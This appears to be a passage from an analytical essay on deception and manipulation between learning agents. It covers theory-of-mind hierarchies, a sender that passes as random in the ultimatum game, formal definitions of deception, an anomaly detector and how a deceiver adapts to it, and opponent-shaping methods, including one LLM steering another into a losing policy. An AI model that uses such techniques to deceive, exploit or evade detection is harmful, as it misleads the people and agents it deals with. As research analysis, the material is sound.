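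Sane and colleagues recognise that others could use their approach to deceive people, and they call for work on counter-deception. They point out that D-BOS works only in games with a fixed set of known roles, not in open-ended conversation. That limits the immediate danger, but it also limits how far one can generalise the claim that the method is easy to inspect, because a person's beliefs about a negotiating partner are much harder to list than the roles in Avalon.

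An audit that included the observers would be more informative. Auditors could measure the probability that observers assign to the shaper's true role over many games, and check whether the average log of that probability is lower than it would be if the observers had seen nothing. They could also test for hidden influence by giving the observers an accurate description of the shaper's current policy and letting them adjust to it. An advantage that depends only on keeping the shaper's role private should remain after they adjust.

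## Exploiting an observer that reasons less deeply

Describing the shaper's policy to an observer helps only if the observer can use the description. Some observers can't work out that policy themselves, because the shaper plans by simulating them and they can't represent an agent that does so. A shaper can exploit this by reasoning one step further than its target.

### Depth of mentalising

A card player may have a belief about an opponent's hand, a belief about what the opponent thinks the player holds, and so on. An agent's depth of mentalising is how many of these layers it can represent. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, start counting at −1:

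| Depth | What the agent represents |
|---|---|
| −1 | Nothing about the other agent's mind; it only reacts |
| 0 | What kind of agent the other is |
| 1 | What the other believes about it |
| 2 | What the other thinks it believes about the other |

A naive learner has depth −1, and a BBM shaper has depth 1. Other papers number the levels differently. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), for example, assigns order 0 to an agent that treats its partner as part of the environment.

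The formal model is the interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005. In an ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), an agent can't see the full state of its environment, so it acts on a belief about that state. In the interactive version, an agent of depth $k$ also has a belief about the other agent's type,

$$\theta_{k-1} = \langle \psi,\; b_{k-1} \rangle$$

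where $\psi$ is the other agent's persona, meaning its goals and abilities, and $b_{k-1}$ is its own belief. That belief is about types of depth $k-2$, and so on down to depth −1.

If an agent of depth 0 tried to model one of depth 1, it would face an infinite regress. The deeper agent chooses its actions by simulating the shallower one, so the shallower agent's model would have to contain a model of itself, which would have to contain a model of the deeper agent, and so on. The hierarchy avoids this by letting each agent model only agents below it. Alon and colleagues conclude that shallow agents are "doomed to be manipulated" by deeper ones.

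That conclusion is too strong. A shallow agent can't derive a deeper agent's behaviour from that agent's beliefs, but it could still learn the behaviour as a habit, without knowing the reason for it. Standard game theory avoids the regress in another way, by looking for strategies that are best responses to each other and assuming that everyone knows them.

Reasoning more deeply also takes much more computation. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent of depth $k$ with $|M|$ possible models of the other agent has to solve $|M|^k$ planning problems. The paper cites an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels.

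### A sender that passes as random

Alon and colleagues' main example is the iterated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. They divide the money as proposed if the receiver accepts, and both get nothing otherwise.

The receiver has depth 0 and thinks it faces one of three simple senders. One makes random offers and ignores the receiver's responses. The other two want to keep a minimum share, 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. These threshold senders start with offers close to zero, then offer more after a refusal and less after an acceptance. A receiver that recognises a threshold sender should refuse low offers until the sender reaches its limit. Refusing a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept them.

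A sender of depth 1 can simulate all of this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would be unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and stops bargaining, and the sender then cuts its offers sharply.

The opening offer can be very strong evidence of the sender's type. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the game in which threshold senders are about 22,000 times as likely to open with 0 as with 0.1. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often. If the receiver starts by giving each type a probability of 1/3, an opening offer of only 0.1 raises the probability it gives the random sender to about 0.999.

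The receiver still takes the sender to be random after the low offers that follow. A random sender produces every sequence of 12 offers with the same probability, $(1/11)^{12}$, so twelve offers of 0.1 are exactly as likely as any particular mixture of high and low ones. The receiver has also almost ruled out its other hypotheses by then, and it uses Bayes' rule only to compare how well its hypotheses predict the offers, not to test whether the best one fits well.

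A person might look at the average instead. The average of twelve random offers has an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.09, so an average of 0.15 would be almost four standard deviations too low.

The receiver is vulnerable because its list of hypotheses is incomplete. Suppose it also considered a sender that opens high and then offers 0.1 nine times out of ten, and gave this type a probability of 1% after the opening offer. Each offer of 0.1 would favour the new type over the random sender by almost ten to one. After three such offers, the new type's probability would be about 90%. The receiver wouldn't need to understand why anyone would behave like that. However, a sender that reasons more deeply could respond by finding another pattern that the receiver hadn't considered.

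In the simulations, the receiver believed for all 12 rounds that the sender was random. On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when the sender's minimum was 0.1, and 70% more when it was 0.5. These figures depend partly on the receiver's expectation that random offers would average 0.5. They don't measure how much the receiver lost compared with facing an honest sender.

### Four conditions for a deceptive policy

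An earlier preprint of the study, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, defines a deceptive policy by three conditions, and the 2026 version adds a fourth. The first is that the policy $\pi^\dagger$ is worth at least as much to the deceiver as any other policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi^\dagger} \ge V^{\pi}$$

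This condition represents the deceiver's ulterior motive, but an honest policy also meets it whenever honesty earns the most reward. It also excludes deceivers who would have done better by being honest. If BBM trains an agent to hide its role even when hiding loses it points, the agent doesn't count as deceptive, however thoroughly it fools the others. A better test would be whether the policy gains reward because of the false belief.

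The second condition is that, for some set of rounds, the target considers a false type $\theta^\star$ at least as likely as the deceiver's true type $\theta^\dagger$:

$$P(\theta^\star \mid h_t) \ge P(\theta^\dagger \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of play so far. The inequality allows ties, so an Avalon observer that starts with a belief of 0.5 and learns nothing satisfies it. An observer that starts with a probability of 0.1 that a player is a spy satisfies it before the spy has done anything. But if a spy reduces an observer's belief in its true role from 0.95 to 0.55, the inequality fails, even though the spy has misled the observer badly.

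Including an agent's beliefs in its type also creates a problem. A target can't represent a deeper agent's full beliefs, so it would be wrong about the type of every deeper agent, including one that was trying to help. Alon and colleagues therefore apply the condition separately to the persona and to the layers of belief that both agents can represent. For example, a deceiver might pretend to be a friend and to think that the target is one too.

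The third condition is that the false belief leads the target to act against its own interests. Alon and colleagues measure the loss as regret, which compares the target's expected payoff with what it would have earned if it had reasoned deeply enough to see through the deception:

$$\text{Reg}_t = E_{\text{target}}[u_t] - E_{\text{deeper target}}[u_t]$$

A negative value is a loss for the target. The measure compares a receiver of depth 0 with a receiver of depth 2. In the 2024 ultimatum study, Alon and colleagues found that the depth-2 receiver also deceives the sender. Even if it would accept any offer, it pretends to have a minimum of 0.35 and refuses low offers until the sender raises them. The measure can therefore count as a loss the money that the target could have made by deceiving the sender.

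The target can't calculate this regret, so Alon and colleagues estimate it by subtracting the reward the target expected from the reward it received, which measures disappointment. A receiver that expects 0.5 and gets 0.1 has an estimated regret of −0.4, even if no receiver could have got more than 0.2 from this sender. A truly random sender that happens to make low offers also produces a negative estimate.

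Deception can also leave its target better off. Suppose a receiver would refuse six offers from a threshold sender and then get 0.5 in each of the other six rounds, earning 3 in total. If a deeper sender passed as random and offered 0.3 every time, the receiver's false belief would lead it to accept all 12 offers and earn 3.6.

Other formal work does not require the target to suffer a loss. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines lying as saying something one believes to be false, with the intention that someone else believes it, and allows that white lies can be kind. In a chapter on deception in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020), the deceiver may aim only to make the target believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Alon and colleagues say that the target of manipulation may gain in a cooperative setting, and that they are studying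 competitive ones. Their loss condition therefore reflects their choice of games more than the nature of deception.

A false belief about type isn't sufficient for deception either, even when the receiver loses by it. In the 2024 study, a receiver of depth 2 assumed that its partner had depth 1. When it met a simple threshold sender, the low offers didn't look like those of a deceiver pretending to be random, so it concluded that the sender really was random. It accepted most of the offers and never found out that the sender would have offered more if it had refused. The receiver earned little because of its false belief, but the sender had no model of the receiver and planned nothing. Alon and colleagues say that a deceiver installs the false belief "knowingly", but their inequalities don't include this condition.

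The fourth condition is that the deceiver reasons more deeply than the target, so that the target doesn't detect the deception. Alon and colleagues conclude that deception needs theory of mind, the ability to reason about other agents' beliefs and goals. But the green soldier in Rescue the General learned to mislead others by trial and error, without being given an explicit model of their beliefs. Alon and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that most research on deceptive AI concerns agents that learn without such models.

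The definition also covers some ordinary bargaining that few people would call deceptive. When a receiver of depth 0 refuses low offers to make a threshold sender raise them, Alon and colleagues count this as deception, because it plants "false beliefs" in the sender's "mind". But the sender tracks only the lowest and highest offers it will consider, and has no belief about the receiver that could be false.

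### Detecting a sender one can't understand

A receiver that can't explain the sender's behaviour may still notice that it is odd. Alon and colleagues gave their receiver an anomaly detector, the ℵ-mechanism, named after the Hebrew letter aleph. It runs two checks on every type of sender the receiver knows:

1. Typical behaviour. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses each with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. It then compares the results with the compressed size of the real offers. A long run of identical offers compresses too well to look random.
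2. Expected reward. The receiver simulates how much it would have earned from that type by now, and checks whether its actual total is within the usual range.

The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. Once it has ruled out every type, it refuses all further offers, and both agents earn nothing from then on.

The refusal also hurts the receiver, but it works as a threat because a sender that reasons more deeply can predict it. Alon and colleagues let the sender know exactly how the detector works. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and give the receiver enough to keep the total within range. Eventually it would have had to give up too much to keep pretending, so it triggered the detector.

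The defence reduced the ratio of the sender's income to the receiver's by more than 40%, but this ratio also falls when the sender earns less, so the receiver didn't always benefit. Without the defence, the receiver earned about 0.1 per round. Against the sender with a minimum of 0.1, most detector settings increased the receiver's income, and the best doubled it, but some cut it by more than half. Against the sender with a minimum of 0.5, only the most lenient setting helped the receiver. With stricter settings, the sender soon stopped pretending and both agents lost money.

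The defence lowers the receiver's income when the partner really is random. Refusing can't make such a sender more generous, so the receiver just loses the remaining offers. Even with lenient settings, its income fell from 0.5 per round to about 0.4. The probability of a false alarm during the game was a little under 0.5 with the most lenient settings and close to 1 with the strictest. If the defence gains 0.1 per round against pretenders and loses 0.1 against random senders, it raises average income only when pretenders are more common than random senders.

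Alon and colleagues also tested the detector in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. The column player doesn't know which of two games it is playing, while the row player may know. The table shows what the row player wins:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game 2, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

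A simple row player that knows it is in game 1 prefers Top because Top wins 2 on average against a random opponent, while Bottom wins 2/3. When the column player sees Top, it can therefore infer that they are in game 1 and play Middle, losing nothing. A row player of depth 1 instead opens with Bottom. The column player concludes that it is in game 2, plays Left to be safe, and loses 4.

A column player of depth 2 sees through this and answers Bottom with Right, winning 2 a round. The row player is now the shallower reasoner and attributes its opponent's strange choices to noise. With the detector, it instead recognises that no player it knows would behave like this, and switches to the row whose worst outcome is better. In game 1 that row is Top, the honest choice, and both players get 0. The defence works better here than in the ultimatum game because the safe reply to an unknown opponent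 is also the honest one.

### Whether manipulation has to escape detection

Alon and colleagues say that manipulation changes another agent's behaviour, benefits the manipulator and avoids detection. They describe deception as manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. In the preprint, they class opponent shaping as direct manipulation because it interferes with the target's learning. Their example of avoiding detection is a trickster who puts a coin attached to a rod into a vending machine, gets a drink and pulls the coin out again. The trick would fail if the machine compared the number of coins with the number of cans sold.

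The example shows that a manipulator usually has to avoid detection to succeed, but a trickster whom the machine catches has still tried to manipulate it. Detection also depends heavily on the target's own defences. If manipulation required avoiding detection, two senders could make the same offers to two receivers, and only the one facing the more lenient detector would count as a manipulator. The detector also flags many random senders, which have manipulated nobody. Klenk's objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence also applies here.

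It is more useful to ask whether the influence would still work if the receiver knew the sender's policy. If the receiver learned that this sender makes one high offer and then low ones, and raises them when the receiver refuses, it would start refusing. The sender therefore has an advantage only while the receiver doesn't know its policy. The prosecutor doesn't need to keep the judge uninformed, because the judge knows how the test works and convicts anyway.

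### The buyer who takes the wrong fruit

Deception can also lead to general scepticism, which limits further deception. In the 2023 study, Alon and colleagues modelled a buyer choosing between an apple and an orange at opposite ends of a corridor. The buyer walks to one and eats it while a seller watches. The seller then sets prices for a second apple and orange, and the buyer buys one. The seller knows how far away each fruit was but not how much the buyer likes it. The two distances add up to 10, as do the buyer's values for the two fruits and the seller's two prices.

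A simple buyer takes the fruit that is worth more to it after subtracting the number of steps it must walk. If it walks 8 steps for an apple, the seller infers that it values apples at 8 or more and charges just under 8.

Now suppose the apple is 1 step away, the orange is 9 steps away, and the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5. If the buyer walks to the orange, it gains 0.5, but the seller then charges about 9 for a second orange, so the buyer gains only 0.5 more. If the buyer takes the apple instead, it loses 0.5 at first. But a seller that expects simple buyers and started with no idea what this one likes will then charge only about 5 for an orange. The buyer gains about 4.5 from that purchase, for a total of about 4 instead of 1.

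A seller of depth 2 expects this trick. It knows that a buyer might take a very close apple regardless of preference, so it ignores that choice and prices both fruits equally. When a buyer walks a long way for an apple, the seller takes this as especially strong evidence that the buyer likes apples. A buyer of depth 3 can plan around these prices, but it can manage only small deceptions, mainly when the fruits are about equally far away. In this game, most of the benefit of deeper reasoning comes from the first deceptive step.

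The buyer that takes the nearby apple meets all four conditions for deception. It earns more, the seller misjudges the buyer's preferences and charges too little, and the buyer reasons more deeply than the seller. But house buyers often hide their enthusiasm to get a better price, and few people would say this wrongs the seller.

Unlike the agents that Strouse and colleagues trained to hide their goals, these buyers get no reward for concealment. They deceive because they can predict what the seller will infer and they want a different price from the one the seller wants. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind would not produce this behaviour without this conflict over price.

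### How much suspicion is useful

Deeper reasoning can make a target too suspicious. In the 2024 ultimatum study, a receiver of depth 0 needed 2 rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, while one of depth 2 needed 5 because it suspected a trick. Alon and colleagues propose this as a model of paranoia, in which people see hostile plans behind innocent behaviour. The receiver makes this mistake partly because it assumes that its partner always reasons exactly one level less deeply than it does. A receiver that considered several depths could also recognise simple partners.

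*AVCORP* (2026), which applies theory of mind to resisting deception, also assumes that a deceiver reasons one level above its target. It describes an investigator that records how much it suspects each player and keeps second-order beliefs only for those it strongly suspects. This should avoid some of the reasoning needed to treat every player as a deceiver, though a deceiver that never arouses suspicion would escape the closer analysis.

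Current language models are unreliable at reasoning about deeply nested beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing tests overstate reasoning depth, because models can answer seemingly complex questions by taking shortcuts. On questions designed to prevent this, the average accuracy of four frontier models fell from 73.5% at the first order to 20.0% at the fourth. People also struggled. The paper also introduces a method that raised accuracy over strong prompting methods by 22 percentage points at the fourth order and 38.5 at the fifth.

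The low scores at the fourth order give little reassurance about deception, because a shaper needs to reason only one level deeper than its target, and both people and models are much better at the first levels than at the fourth.

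## Shaping how another agent learns

The deceptive sender in the ultimatum game needed a receiver that held beliefs about it. A naive learner has no such beliefs and just takes an action more often after it has been rewarded. A shaper can still steer this kind of learner, because the shaper's actions affect which of the learner's actions are rewarded. Foerster and colleagues built the first method for this, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in 2017.

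### How LOLA works

Where a naive learner tries to raise its current return $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$, a LOLA agent tries to raise the return it will get after the other agent's next learning step, $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$. If that step is small,

$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^\top \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$$

LOLA assumes that the target is a naive learner with step size $\eta$, so that $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$. Substituting this and differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$ gives the direction in which the shaper moves its own parameters:

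$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2}_{\text{shaping term}}$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ measures how much the shaper would gain from each change in the target's policy. The factor $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$, a second derivative, measures how the target's gradient would change if the shaper changed its policy. The full derivative has one more term, which Foerster and colleagues dropped to concentrate on steering the target. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) argues that keeping this term is essential for stable learning.

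A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows what the shaping term does. Let the target cooperate with probability $y$ in every round. The shaper cooperates with probability $p$ after the target has cooperated and $q$ after it has defected, so over a long game it cooperates in a fraction $x = py + q(1-y)$ of rounds. With the payoffs used by Foerster and colleagues, a player starts from −2 a round, loses 1 if it cooperates and gains 2 if the other player does. The averages are therefore

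$$V^1 = -2 - x + 2y, \qquad V^2 = -2 - y + 2x$$

and the target's gradient is

$$\frac{dV^2}{dy} = 2(p - q) - 1$$

So the target learns to cooperate only if $p$ exceeds $q$ by more than a half.

Suppose all three probabilities start at 0.5. The direct term is −0.5 for both $p$ and $q$, so a naive learner in the shaper's place would cooperate less in every situation. But each unit of extra cooperation by the target adds 2 to the shaper's payoff. Raising $p$ increases the target's gradient at a rate of 2, and raising $q$ reduces it at the same rate. With $\eta = 0.5$, the shaping term is therefore +2 for $p$ and −2 for $q$, and the totals are +1.5 and −2.5. Purely out of self-interest, the shaper learns to reward cooperation and punish defection, and so moves towards tit-for-tat.

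In the full game, two LOLA agents with exact gradients ended up playing tit-for-tat about 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 a round, compared with −1.98 for two naive learners. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, which was still much better than the −1.99 the naive learner got against another naive learner.

LOLA needs the target's parameters or an estimate of them from its behaviour, and it works less well with estimates. In a grid game where a player who takes the other's coin gains less than the other loses, LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up their own coins about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that had to estimate them. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead, and it models the other agent as a naive learner even when that agent also uses LOLA.

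### Treating the target's training as a game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed most of these restrictions. In its method, M-FOS, the shaper plays a larger game in which each round is a whole ordinary game followed by the target's learning update. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper looks at the two policies just used and chooses its own policy for the next round. Its reward for each round is its return in that round's ordinary game. It learns by trial and error to maximise the total over 100 rounds, so it needs no derivatives of the target's update.

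Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14, which is less than the −2 the learner could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. With these payoffs, the averages imply that the learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds and M-FOS in about 40%. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then alternated between a policy that only partly repaid cooperation and one that simply defected. The learner's willingness to cooperate kept falling and recovering because its small learning steps never caught up with these changes.

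### Extortion

A shaper can also take the larger share without changing its policy. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered what they called zero-determinant strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with which one player can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. In the extortionate version, as *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* explains, the extortioner's payoff rises by $\chi \ge 1$ for every unit that the other player gains. Measured from the −2 that both get from mutual defection, the relationship is

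$$V^1 + 2 = \chi\,(V^2 + 2)$$

In the simplified game above, a shaper can enforce $\chi = 3$ by always defecting after a defection and cooperating with probability 5/7 after cooperation. If the target cooperates in a fraction $y$ of rounds, the shaper cooperates in $\tfrac{5}{7}y$ of them, whatever pattern the target follows. The payoffs per round are then:

| Target cooperates | Tit-for-tat, each player | Extortion, shaper | Extortion, target |
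|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Half the time | −1.5 | −1.36 | −1.79 |
| Always | −1 | −0.71 | −1.57 |

The target's best reply to the extortionate shaper is to always cooperate, even though the shaper keeps three quarters of the joint gain. If the shaper lowered its probability from 5/7 towards 1/2, it would keep nearly all of that gain, and the target would have almost no reason to cooperate.

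M-FOS learned this strategy when Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with one that could see the shaper's next policy and compute its best reply. The shaper averaged −0.71, which is what the extortioner in the table earns against a fully cooperative target, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line. Switching between policies no longer worked, because this target adjusted to each new policy before playing against it.

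### What happens when shapers meet

Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS agents against each other, starting with naive learners as opponents and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS agents. The resulting play was close to tit-for-tat, and each player averaged −1.01. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also describes M-FOS as commonly exploiting naive learners but reciprocating when two M-FOS agents train to shape each other.

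Meulemans and colleagues explained how agents that take account of others' learning, called shapers, come to cooperate. In their experiments, a shaper first learned to extort naive learners, even if it started out always defecting. When two such extortioners then trained against each other, each one's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more, and they ended up cooperating fully. Shapers that trained in a mixed group with naive learners also learned to cooperate with other shapers. But a group of only shapers never escaped mutual defection. None of them could observe another agent learning from one game to the next, so they could not learn that repaying cooperation produces more of it.

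The same analysis explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent models the other agent as a naive learner that starts from the other agent's current parameters. If it looks only a few steps ahead, the modeled learner still behaves much like the actual other agent, which is also a LOLA agent and resists extortion, so the two cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA look many steps ahead, each agent tried to extort the other and both did badly. A new naive learner trained against one of the resulting policies gave in to the extortion.

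To get these results with neural networks, Meulemans and colleagues had to correct how the shaper assigns credit to its actions. Their method, COALA-PG, credits each action with its effect on all the target's parallel games after the next update. M-FOS's update gave too much weight to the current game, and with the same kind of network, the whole group ended up defecting. The COALA-PG agents had to infer from play what kind of agent they were facing.

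They also tried a game where two players pick apples that grow faster when somebody cleans a nearby river, and either player can briefly freeze the other. Shaped naive learners did more of the cleaning and froze the shaper less often. These learners also earned more than naive learners facing agents trained with other methods, so the shaper increased the total as well as its own share.

In this work the target learns by changing its weights, but a target can also learn in context, without weight changes. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents against a varied set of opponents until they could adapt to a new one within a single episode. Another agent then learned to extort them by exploiting this adaptability. When two of these extortioners trained together, they moved each other towards cooperation, much as in the earlier experiments.

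### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a small change in the ordinary learning rule. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than the agent's average prospects in that situation. Policy gradient methods make actions with positive advantages more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the shaper's advantage $A^1_t$ with

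$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k\Big) A^2_t$$

where $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The derivation assumes that the other agent wants to maximise its return and chooses actions more often the more return it expects from them.

The sum in brackets is positive if recent play has gone well for the shaper and negative if it has gone badly. Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the shaper and +1 for the other agent, and $\beta\gamma = 0.9$. If the sum is +1, the modified advantage is $-0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4$, so the shaper learns to cooperate in such situations. If the sum is −1, the modified advantage is $-0.5 - 0.9 = -1.4$, so the shaper learns not to cooperate. Over time, the other agent learns that treating the shaper well leads to better treatment.

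Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on how the policies are parameterised, LOLA's shaping term also multiplies the two agents' advantages. Their Advantage Alignment agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In a negotiation game where two agents claim shares of several items, ordinary learners claimed as much of every item as they could. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always claimed the maximum.

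In a harder test, five copies of an agent had to share slowly regrowing apples with two greedy agents. The best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 on a normalised scale, while no other method averaged more than 0.94. The formula extends to larger groups by adding one term for each other agent. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses this version. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models, aiming to make them cooperative but hard to exploit.

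### Shaping between language models

In October 2025, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested whether one language model (the shaper) could use repeated games alone to influence how another (the target) learned. Both were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters, and they chose each move by producing a single letter. The target updated its weights after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated its own only after five games. The shaper had no access to the target's weights, but its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

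The games had these payoffs, with the shaper's first:

| Game (first action, second action) | Both first | Shaper first, target second | Shaper second, target first | Both second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Chicken (swerve, go straight) | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |
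| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 6, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The results below are average rewards per round after training. For the first three games, they are also averaged over targets that initially chose the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
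| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.97 | 0.04 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.02 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up defecting in nearly every round while the target kept cooperating. The target could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so it had learned a policy that was bad for it. To reach this point, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the target cooperating, and finally reduced it again. This took longer with targets that started out less cooperative.

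In Chicken, by contrast, the target learned to swerve, which was a sensible reply. The shaper became aggressive early in training, and against a player who always goes straight, swerving earns 1 while going straight earns −5. Two naive learners also ended up with one player swerving and the other going straight, but either could be the one that swerved, whereas the shaper made sure it was the target.

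The cooperative results show that shaping can help the target, but this is largely due to the choice of games. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they both hunt stag, so they only need to coordinate. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the experimenters raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The target still had a reason to defect, so the shaper had to influence it, but the shaper steered it towards mutual cooperation because that outcome now gave the shaper its highest reward.

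The models were small, played games with two moves, and couldn't talk to each other. Negotiating in words might make shaping easier or harder.

### Direct and indirect manipulation

Alon and colleagues, without much discussion, class opponent shaping as direct manipulation, which interferes with how the target makes decisions. They contrast it with indirect manipulation, which works on what the target perceives. The buyer that took the fruit it didn't want was manipulating the seller indirectly, because the seller had a false belief about the buyer but still set prices by the same method. Alon and colleagues also call shaping a white-box method, meaning that the deceiver knows or controls parts of the target's decision-making.

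Researchers who build shaping methods use similar language. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to "manipulate" another player's learning dynamics. The word may be neutral here, as it is when an experimenter manipulates a variable, so its use is weak evidence that shaping is manipulation in the sense that concerns philosophers.

The white-box label fits LOLA when it uses the target's parameters, but not the language-model shaper, which had access only to moves. "Direct" is also misleading, because even LOLA never edits the target's weights and changes the target's gradient only by playing differently. Editing those weights or falsifying the rewards the target receives would be direct interference.

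The remaining difference is whether the shaper changes the target's beliefs about the shaper or the target's policy. This difference is real but less important than it sounds, since the shaping term has the same form in both cases and D-BOS applies it to beliefs. The in-context learners don't fit either category well. Their weights stay fixed during an episode, and their behaviour changes because they have seen more of the other player's moves. One could describe this as learning or as updating a belief, and it would be strange if the choice of description decided whether somebody had manipulated them.

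### Real moves and real payoffs

The best defence of shaping is that the target learns only from moves the shaper really makes and payoffs the target really receives. If the target learns to cooperate, that is because cooperating brought it higher payoffs in the games it has just played. A tit-for-tat player teaches in the same way, and so does a supplier who offers good terms only to customers who pay on time. Few people would call the supplier manipulative, even if the terms exist only to change how customers behave.

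A naive learner's update would be right only if the shaper played the same way next time. M-FOS gains by changing its play: it rewards cooperation until the target cooperates, then stops. The payoffs the target has seen are real but mislead it about future payoffs, much as the prosecutor who ran three tests and reported one misled the judge with a true result. A target that knew the plan and could act on it would defect and get at least −2.

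This objection doesn't apply to every shaper. If a target learned that its opponent would play tit-for-tat forever, it would cooperate sooner. It would do the same if it learned that its opponent was playing a fixed extortionate strategy, since cooperating is also the best reply to that. In both cases the naive learner is right to treat the shaper as fixed.

The charge of manipulation is plausible when a shaper has learned to profit from the target's false assumption. The assumption being false is not enough, since it is just as false between two naive learners. One could test for this by freezing the shaper's policy at various points in training and letting the target train fully against each frozen version. If the shaper's advantage disappears, it depended on the target being out of date.

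### Extortion and reciprocity

In the simplified game, tit-for-tat and extortion both defect after the target defects. They differ only in how likely they are to cooperate after the target cooperates, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 5/7 for extortion. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* treats tit-for-tat as an extortion strategy with $\chi = 1$. Both strategies make the target's payoff depend on what it has just done, so a definition of manipulation based only on that mechanism has to include both strategies or exclude both.

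Extortion and tit-for-tat differ in who gains, but whether extortion leaves the target worse off depends on the baseline. Mutual defection gives each player −2. Against the extortioner, a target that always cooperates gets −1.57, a gain of 0.43, while the shaper gains 1.29. With tit-for-tat, each would gain 1. The target does worse than it would with a fairer partner but better than it would with another naive learner. This is unfair, but an unfair division isn't necessarily manipulation, just as a monopolist can openly charge a high price without deceiving anyone about it.

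*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes Press and Dyson's strategies as allowing "manipulation and extortion". That could be right if manipulation includes pressure short of coercion. The extortioner holds back part of the benefit of cooperation because it knows the target will settle for the rest. But settling is a good choice if the extortioner won't change its strategy, and at least in that case, it seems better to call this hard bargaining.

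Lu and colleagues point out that a target could in principle overcome extortion if it took into account that the extortioner can also change its policy. It could then refuse to cooperate until it got better terms. If the extortioner is still learning, a target that treats it as fixed may be giving up a better deal because of a false assumption. The same extortionate strategy, played against the same target, would therefore rely on that false assumption only if the shaper is still learning.

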